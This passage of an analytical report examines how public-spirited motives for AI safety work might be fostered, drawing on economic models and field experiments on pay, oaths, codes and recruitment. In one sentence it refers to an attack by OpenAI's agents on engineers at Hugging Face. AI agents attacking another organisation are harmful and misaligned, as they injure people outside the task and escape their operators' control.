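The signatories had asked the government for help, so the letter's success should be measured by government action as well as by the labs' budgets. Yet at the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress to limit the speed of self-improving AI. Public money for the pacing tools would be the most direct sign that the letter had worked.

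To find out whether professional loyalty affects spending inside companies, researchers would need figures for each lab's safety staff and computing power before and after July 2026, and the share of its employees who signed. Larger increases at labs where a larger share signed would suggest an effect, but labs that already cared about safety probably also had more signatories. Changes at labs without a recent accident would be more informative, especially if managers could show that they had acted on a request from their staff.

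## Whether public-spirited motives for safety work can be encouraged

The AI workers who signed letters, resigned or gave up money mostly acted on concerns they already had. Labs and governments could try to encourage such concerns, so that more people choose safety work and do it well. They would need to make people more willing to sacrifice their own interests for those outside their group or firm.

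*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) described two ways to get AI researchers to choose designs that benefit society. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and bonuses, constrain or reward researchers who might prefer to do something else. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to choose those designs. Baum thought earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and neglected the social psychology of AI researchers.

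### Norms, messengers, framing and stigma

Baum suggested several intrinsic measures:

- building social norms, so that researchers think they should pursue beneficial AI;
- choosing messengers whom researchers respect;
- framing beneficial work in ways that make it more appealing;
- attaching a stigma to AI that does not benefit society.

He also argued that people's motives can decide whether an extrinsic measure works. Laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, even though they are rarely enforced. But a ban on flag burning might lead more people to burn flags in protest.

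A law requiring 60 days of testing before a release could lead to careful testing or merely delay the release. Inspectors could easily check that the 60 days had passed, but not how hard the staff had looked for faults. Researchers who thought the law sensible would probably search thoroughly, while those who resented it might just wait for the period to end.

Baum took his examples from other fields because there was little research on promoting beneficial AI. They show what might work, but not how much difference it would make. Stigma looks like the riskiest of his measures, because people whose self-image depends partly on their lab may defend it when it is attacked.

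In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum contrasts "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, with "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. The atomic scientists who stayed at Los Alamos out of curiosity were intellectualists. Baum recommends building a societalist norm by starting with present harms, such as discrimination or unsafe medical AI, because researchers accept their importance more readily. He expects the norm to last as AI becomes more powerful, just as norms against slavery and racism have lasted.

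More than 1,300 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, so concern about AI's effects on society is now respectable inside the industry. But the letter does not show that a norm persuaded them, since many may have changed their minds because the technology had become more dangerous.

Appeals to researchers' better motives are common. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, for example, lists harms from AI and then urges scientists and engineers not to accept them as inevitable. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm. This advice draws on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments, so it has more evidence behind it than most appeals. But it was meant to improve public understanding, and a message that persuades voters may have no effect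 on engineers working to a release date.

### Workers who care about the mission

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak model how much effort people make when they care about what their organisation does. A worker carries out a project that either succeeds or fails. Her effort, $e$, is the probability of success, and it costs her $e^2/2$. If the project succeeds, she receives a bonus, $b$, and satisfaction worth $\theta$ because she believes in the mission. She therefore chooses $e$ to maximise:

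$$e(b+\theta) - \frac{e^2}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = b + \theta$$

Belief in the mission raises a worker's effort as much as a bonus of the same size, but it costs her employer nothing. If she values success at $\theta$, her employer values it at $\pi$, and she has no good alternative job, the employer's best bonus is $(\pi - \theta)/2$, or zero if $\theta \geq \pi$. The table gives an invented example with $\pi = 0.4$.

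| Worker's belief in the mission | Best bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

In the model, a bigger bonus always makes the same person work harder. But the workers with the smallest bonuses make the most effort, because employers don't need to offer much to people who already believe in the mission. Someone who compared the three workplaces might therefore wrongly conclude that bonuses discourage effort.

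If workers could move to a profitable industry, however, their employer has to match what they could get there, minus the value they place on its mission. A government safety institute that competes with frontier labs for researchers can therefore pay less than the labs do, but only by as much as its staff value its work.

Besley and Ghatak take people's motives as given and do not ask how to create them. They mainly suggest matching workers with organisations that share their aims. They expect staff to lose motivation and get less done if an outsider, such as a donor or politician, forces their organisation to change its mission.

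*Motivational Investments and Financial Incentives* (Ghatak and Wahhaj, 2024) models an employer that can spend money on motivating its workers. The employer can invest in "guilt", which makes workers feel worse about falling short of the effort it prescribes, or in "inspiration", which makes effort less of a burden. Guilt resembles the discomfort in Akerlof and Kranton's equation, which people feel when they depart from their group's ideal. A lab could use either kind of investment to get more careful testing or to get a faster release.

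### What the worker counts as success

A frontier lab can succeed by releasing an AI system before its rivals or by making sure the system is safe. Suppose, as a simple extension of the model, that an engineer puts separate effort into each goal. The lab pays a bonus worth 0.3 for a release and 0.1 for a thorough safety test, and her devotion to her work is worth 0.4.

If she is devoted to the lab's victory, she puts 0.7 effort into the release and 0.1 into the test. If she is devoted to safe outcomes, she puts 0.3 into the release and 0.5 into the test. The test gets five times as much effort in the second case, even though she cares just as strongly and the lab pays her the same. If her working hours are limited, devotion to victory could take even more time away from testing.

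A lab that seeks passionate, mission-driven recruits may get more speed, more safety work or both. The saviour premium makes the desire to win hard to distinguish from concern for safety, because an engineer who thinks her lab must win to protect the world can act on that concern by finishing the model sooner. An interviewer would learn more by asking candidates what they would do if a rival were about to release a safe model first than by asking how much they care about safety.

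### Meeting the people who benefit

Public administration researchers have studied a similar motive, called public service motivation, since James Perry and Lois Wise described it in 1990. It is a disposition to respond to motives found mainly in public institutions. Perry's 1996 questionnaire measures four parts of it: attraction to policymaking, commitment to the public interest, compassion and self-sacrifice.

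People who score high on questions about public-spirited motives tend to report that they work harder. But people often rate both their own motives and their own performance, and someone who wants to look good can exaggerate both, so experiments give better evidence.

Adam Grant and colleagues (2007) studied people who phoned a university's alumni to ask for donations. Some callers briefly met a student whose scholarship came from this money. A month later, they were spending 142 per cent more time on the phone each week and raising 171 per cent more than before. Only a few dozen callers took part, so the true effect may be much smaller. Nicola Bellé (2013) found a similar effect among nurses at an Italian public hospital who assembled surgical kits for use abroad. Contact with someone who had benefited from such work improved the nurses' performance, especially if they already had high public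 service motivation.

Safety researchers rarely meet the people their work protects, because nobody can identify who would have been harmed by an accident that was prevented. But they could meet people whom AI has already harmed. Staff at OpenAI, for instance, could talk to the engineers at Hugging Face who dealt with the attack by OpenAI's agents. This would cost little, and a lab could test it by arranging the meetings for some teams before others and comparing how many faults each group finds.

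Appeals to public service are a less reliable way to recruit people. Elizabeth Linos (2018) sent residents of Chattanooga, Tennessee, postcards inviting them to apply to the police. A message about serving the community did not attract more applicants than a plain postcard, perhaps because people who wanted to serve were already planning to apply. Messages about the challenge of the job or a long-term career tripled the number of applications, with no visible loss of quality.

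### Two posters in Zambia

An advertisement that stresses careers could still attract less public-spirited people. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this when Zambia's government created a new job for health workers in remote areas. The government wanted two workers for each of 167 communities in 48 districts.

The researchers randomly assigned half the districts to a poster stressing community service and the other half to one stressing career opportunities. The community poster promised skills to "prevent illness and promote health for your family and neighbors". The career poster mentioned contact with medical experts and a path to jobs such as nurse and clinical officer. The qualifications were the same, and neither poster gave the salary.

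The posters attracted 2,457 applications, and 1,585 eligible applicants came to an interview. The researchers measured applicants' concern for others by asking whether they saw themselves in the community in five to ten years, and how much they felt the community's interests overlapped with their own.

| Applicants at interview | Community poster | Career poster | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
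| School exam score | 23.3 | 24.8 | Yes |
| Wanted a higher-ranked health job | 19% | 25% | Yes |
| Concern for others | 2.51 | 2.34 | No |

The career poster drew more able and more ambitious applicants. They may also have been less concerned about others on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The highest-ranked applicants showed no such difference. Selection panels mostly chose from this top group, so those hired through the career poster were more able than the other hires and equally public-spirited.

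All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities. Any later difference in their work should therefore have come from who applied rather than what they expected to gain. Those who had answered the career poster made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30 per cent more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 per cent. Career ambition also drew few recruits away, as only five of the 307 graduates had applied for training towards a higher post by 2019.

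Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what applicants could have earned elsewhere. Someone with little ability might take the job for the money, but a very able person could earn more in another job, so she would apply only if she also cared about the community. The American Economic Association also stresses these outside options in its summary of the experiment.

This explanation is less encouraging for frontier labs. They pay more than almost any other employer of AI researchers, so a talented applicant gives up little money by joining one, and her decision to apply is weak evidence of her motives. Turning down an even higher offer is better evidence. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers enormous pay packages, and Dario Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had refused to leave. But these employees also held shares in a company whose value was rising fast,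 and some may have disliked Meta.

Government institutes are closer to the Zambian case, because they can advertise an interesting career but can't match a lab's pay. The experiment suggests they don't need to worry about attracting ambitious applicants, as long as they choose carefully among them.

### When payment replaces a motive

Paying people can weaken a motive they already had, an effect economists call crowding out. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) tested this in Gothenburg, Sweden, by inviting students to become blood donors. They offered some students nothing, others about $7, and a third group a choice between taking the $7 and giving it to charity.

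Among women, 52 per cent agreed to become donors without payment, but only 30 per cent agreed when they could earn $7. When they could give the money to charity, 53 per cent agreed. The payment had no significant effect on men. One explanation is that women worried that accepting a small payment would make a generous act look selfish, and that giving the money away removed this worry.

Other payments have had no such effect. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran an experiment with gift cards. Rewards increased the number of people who gave blood, and more valuable rewards increased it more. But many of the extra donors came from nearby drives that offered no reward.

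Field experiments on salaries also give mixed results. According to Ashraf and colleagues, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that higher pay attracted better-qualified applicants to government jobs, and that these applicants were no less concerned for others. But Deserranno (2019) found that higher expected earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying for a job promoting health and selling goods for a charity. That job's mix of sales and service may explain the difference, since high expected earnings could have made it look more like sales.

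Labs already pay safety staff well. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares. Salaries like this are unlikely to insult anyone in an industry where engineers who work on speed earn similar amounts, and paying safety staff much less would suggest that their work mattered less. The problem of nearby blood drives seems more relevant, because a lab that raises safety salaries may mostly attract researchers from other labs or from government. That would increase its own safety investment but not the industry's.

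Penalties can weaken motives too. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a fine of about $3 for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents may have stopped thinking of lateness as unfair to the staff and started treating the fine as a price for extra childcare.

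California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. To a lab that earns billions of dollars a year, that could look like the price of skipping a safety report. Even a small fine may deter labs if people in the industry see breaking the law as shameful, as Baum's dog owners presumably see leaving a mess. Otherwise, the fine would have to be large enough to hurt the lab financially.

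### Codes and oaths

A profession can also try to strengthen its members' motives by writing them down. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, and asked each to imagine joining a company as a lead developer.

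The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, mostly drawn from dilemmas that programmers had discussed online. In one, they could either download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay longer at work.

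The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, called an up-to-date code "an admirable thing" but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour (NC State, 2018).

With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a question that split people evenly. The comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the test shows that the code added little to a general reminder but leaves open whether such reminders help. McNamara and colleagues note that several studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

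The same study also included a situation resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Forty-two of the 105 professionals and 12 of the 63 students were willing to write such software. But none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to, compared with about 27 per cent of the other students. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so those students may have been more careful anyway or may have recognised the right answer. Still, training that describes a real accident and the decisions behind it seems more promising than another list of principles, and AI labs had several accidents in 2026 that they could use.

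Oaths have done better in experiments than this code did. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, in an online game where players could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased honest reporting, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The wording matters, because the other 11 oaths made no significant difference.

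A lab could ask the people who write a safety report to sign a specific promise that they have not left out any result that would worry a regulator. This might reduce the dishonesty on an employer's behalf that studies of loyal workers describe. But the people in the tax game took their oath shortly before deciding, acted alone and had little money at stake. An engineer's promise might be months old when her manager asks her to change a report.

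### Safety careers in government

Baum (2018) thought it would be hard to attract AI experts to government while companies offered so many well-paid jobs. He suggested that strong societalist norms could lead some to take a government job at a lower salary because they thought it was the right thing to do. He cited as models the fellowships that the American Association for the Advancement of Science and IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation, use to place scientists and engineers in government for a limited time.

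Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, shows that a government can recruit from the labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the institute advertised research jobs that paid up to about £145,000, a lot for the British civil service but much less than a senior researcher could earn at a frontier lab. By the logic of the Zambian experiment, skilled people who accept the lower pay probably care about the work. Some may also want to live in London, or expect a few years at the institute to make them more valuable to a lab later.

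A government can damage this motivation by changing what an institute is for. Besley and Ghatak warned that motivation in public bodies may fall when a new government imposes new policies on them. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation that had held innovators back. Someone who had joined to prevent accidents might still have found useful work there, because the centre continued to test models for security risks. The institute's first director had left in February, but senior officials often leave after a change of president, so her departure is weak evidence about the staff's motives. Britain also renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security", which signalled a narrower focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons.

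Fixed-term programmes require a smaller sacrifice. In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, which would hire about 1,000 technologists for two years on salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. It appealed to people's wish to serve the country and offered help finding a private-sector job afterwards, much as the Zambian career poster offered both useful work and promotion. The programme was meant to modernise government technology rather than make AI safer, but the government could recruit safety evaluators the same way. However, evaluators who expect to join an AI company in two years may hesitate to criticise it.

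Private fellowships also train people for safety work. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that about four in five of its alumni work on AI safety. This figure does not show how many of them the programme persuaded, because most people who apply already want that kind of career. MATS could find out by offering places by lottery to applicants who just missed selection, then comparing the winners with the losers a few years later.

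Government jobs could make labs less careful. If an institute hires a lab's most cautious researchers, the remaining staff will on average be keener on speed, as happens after a wave of resignations. This risk is worth taking if the institute can delay or change a dangerous release, but harder to justify if it can only publish its findings. Hiring new graduates or academics instead would avoid the problem.

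### Patriotism as a reason for caution

People who love their country could support AI safety for their country's sake, since an AI accident would hurt its citizens. This argument might persuade officials and engineers who care little about humanity as a whole. It would also appeal to patriotism without appealing to the wish to dominate other countries.

The best evidence that such an appeal can work comes from research on climate change. Katherine Mason, Madalina Vlasceanu and John Jost (2024) showed Americans a message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic and as a means of preserving the American way of life. The message increased belief in climate change and support for environmental policies among both liberals and conservatives. Results in other countries were mixed, and stating support for a policy is much easier than delaying a valuable product.

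Nobody seems to have published a similar test with AI developers. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment with the American public did not include a patriotic argument for safety. Researchers could tell some engineers that their country deserves reliable AI, tell others that the world does, and ask them all to choose between an earlier release and a longer test.

Appeals to patriotism could easily backfire. Patriotism can turn into nationalism when people feel threatened, and a speech about protecting America may remind its audience of China. The government can also use patriotic language against a careful company, as Pete Hegseth did in the dispute with Anthropic. Arguments about specific harms to citizens, such as an attack on hospitals, would be safer than arguments about national greatness.

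### Whether motives can outweigh competition

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters. In the models of Han and colleagues, carelessness spreads because careless developers do better than careful ones. A public-spirited lab that moves more slowly may lose its customers, its investors and eventually its influence. Its directors may also replace a chief executive who gives up too much profit.

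But a motive can help even if it doesn't outweigh competition by itself. In the earlier invented example based on Askell and colleagues' conditions, two careful labs got 8 points each. A lab that cared only about its points needed at least a two-thirds chance that its rival would be careful to justify being careful itself.

Now suppose that the lab's leaders also value having been careful, at $m$ points. The chance they need falls to:

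$$p = \frac{2 - m}{3}$$

If $m$ is 1, the lab will be careful if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that its rival will be too, so it is willing to cooperate with a rival it doesn't fully trust. It would still be careless if it were sure that its rival would be. Researchers who see staff at other labs as colleagues may supply some of the trust it needs. If $m$ reaches 2, the lab will be careful whatever its rival does.

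The sceptic is right about very large prizes. If every payoff in the example were 100 times larger and $m$ were still 1, the lab would need a 66.3 per cent chance instead of 66.7 per cent. So motives probably matter less in a decision to give up the lead than in the many small decisions that never reach the board, such as whether to investigate an odd test result.

The effect of encouraging public-spirited motives also depends on whose motives change. If the most ambitious developer sets everyone's level of caution, as in Polborn's model, making a careful lab's staff more conscientious would achieve little. Encouraging these motives at the least careful lab could help more, but that lab has the least reason to allow it.

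Public-spirited workers can also support rules that bind every lab. Under a common rule, a lab no longer falls behind by being the only careful one, so its workers don't have to choose between their conscience and their company's survival. Whistleblower protection also makes it less risky for workers to act on their motives, without strengthening those motives. Extrinsic measures like these can largely guide decisions that outsiders can observe, such as release dates, while intrinsic motives influence the quality of work that outsiders can't see.

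### Civic language as advertising

A company can profit from sounding public-spirited. In an example from Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer's expected gain rises from 0.04 to 0.09 when a worker who had no interest in its mission comes to value it at 0.2, and the employer also pays her a smaller bonus. The employer gains whether or not it is sincere about the mission, provided the worker believes in it.

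Talk of good works can also make employees behave worse. John List and Fatemeh Momeni (2021) hired more than 3,000 people online for a short job and told some of them that the employer gave money to charity. Those people were 24 per cent more likely to cheat on their main task than people who heard nothing about charity, perhaps because they felt they had already done some good. An engineer who thinks of her lab as the responsible one might similarly feel entitled to skip a tedious test. The online workers had no lasting tie to their employer, though, and may have felt less obliged to it than a lab's staff would.

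Besley and Ghatak suggest that trustees who protect an organisation's mission can help it keep motivated staff, who then have less reason to fear that managers will abandon the mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI could both do this. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with him. Trustees may be unable to enforce the mission unless employees care more about it than about the organisation or its leaders.

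Labs could make what they say publicly about safety more credible by backing it with actions that cost them money. A company that says it wants everyone to build AI safely could publish its best safety methods, even when doing so would help a competitor win customers. It could also give an outside body the power to delay a release, and pay its executives the same bonus whether or not the body used that power.
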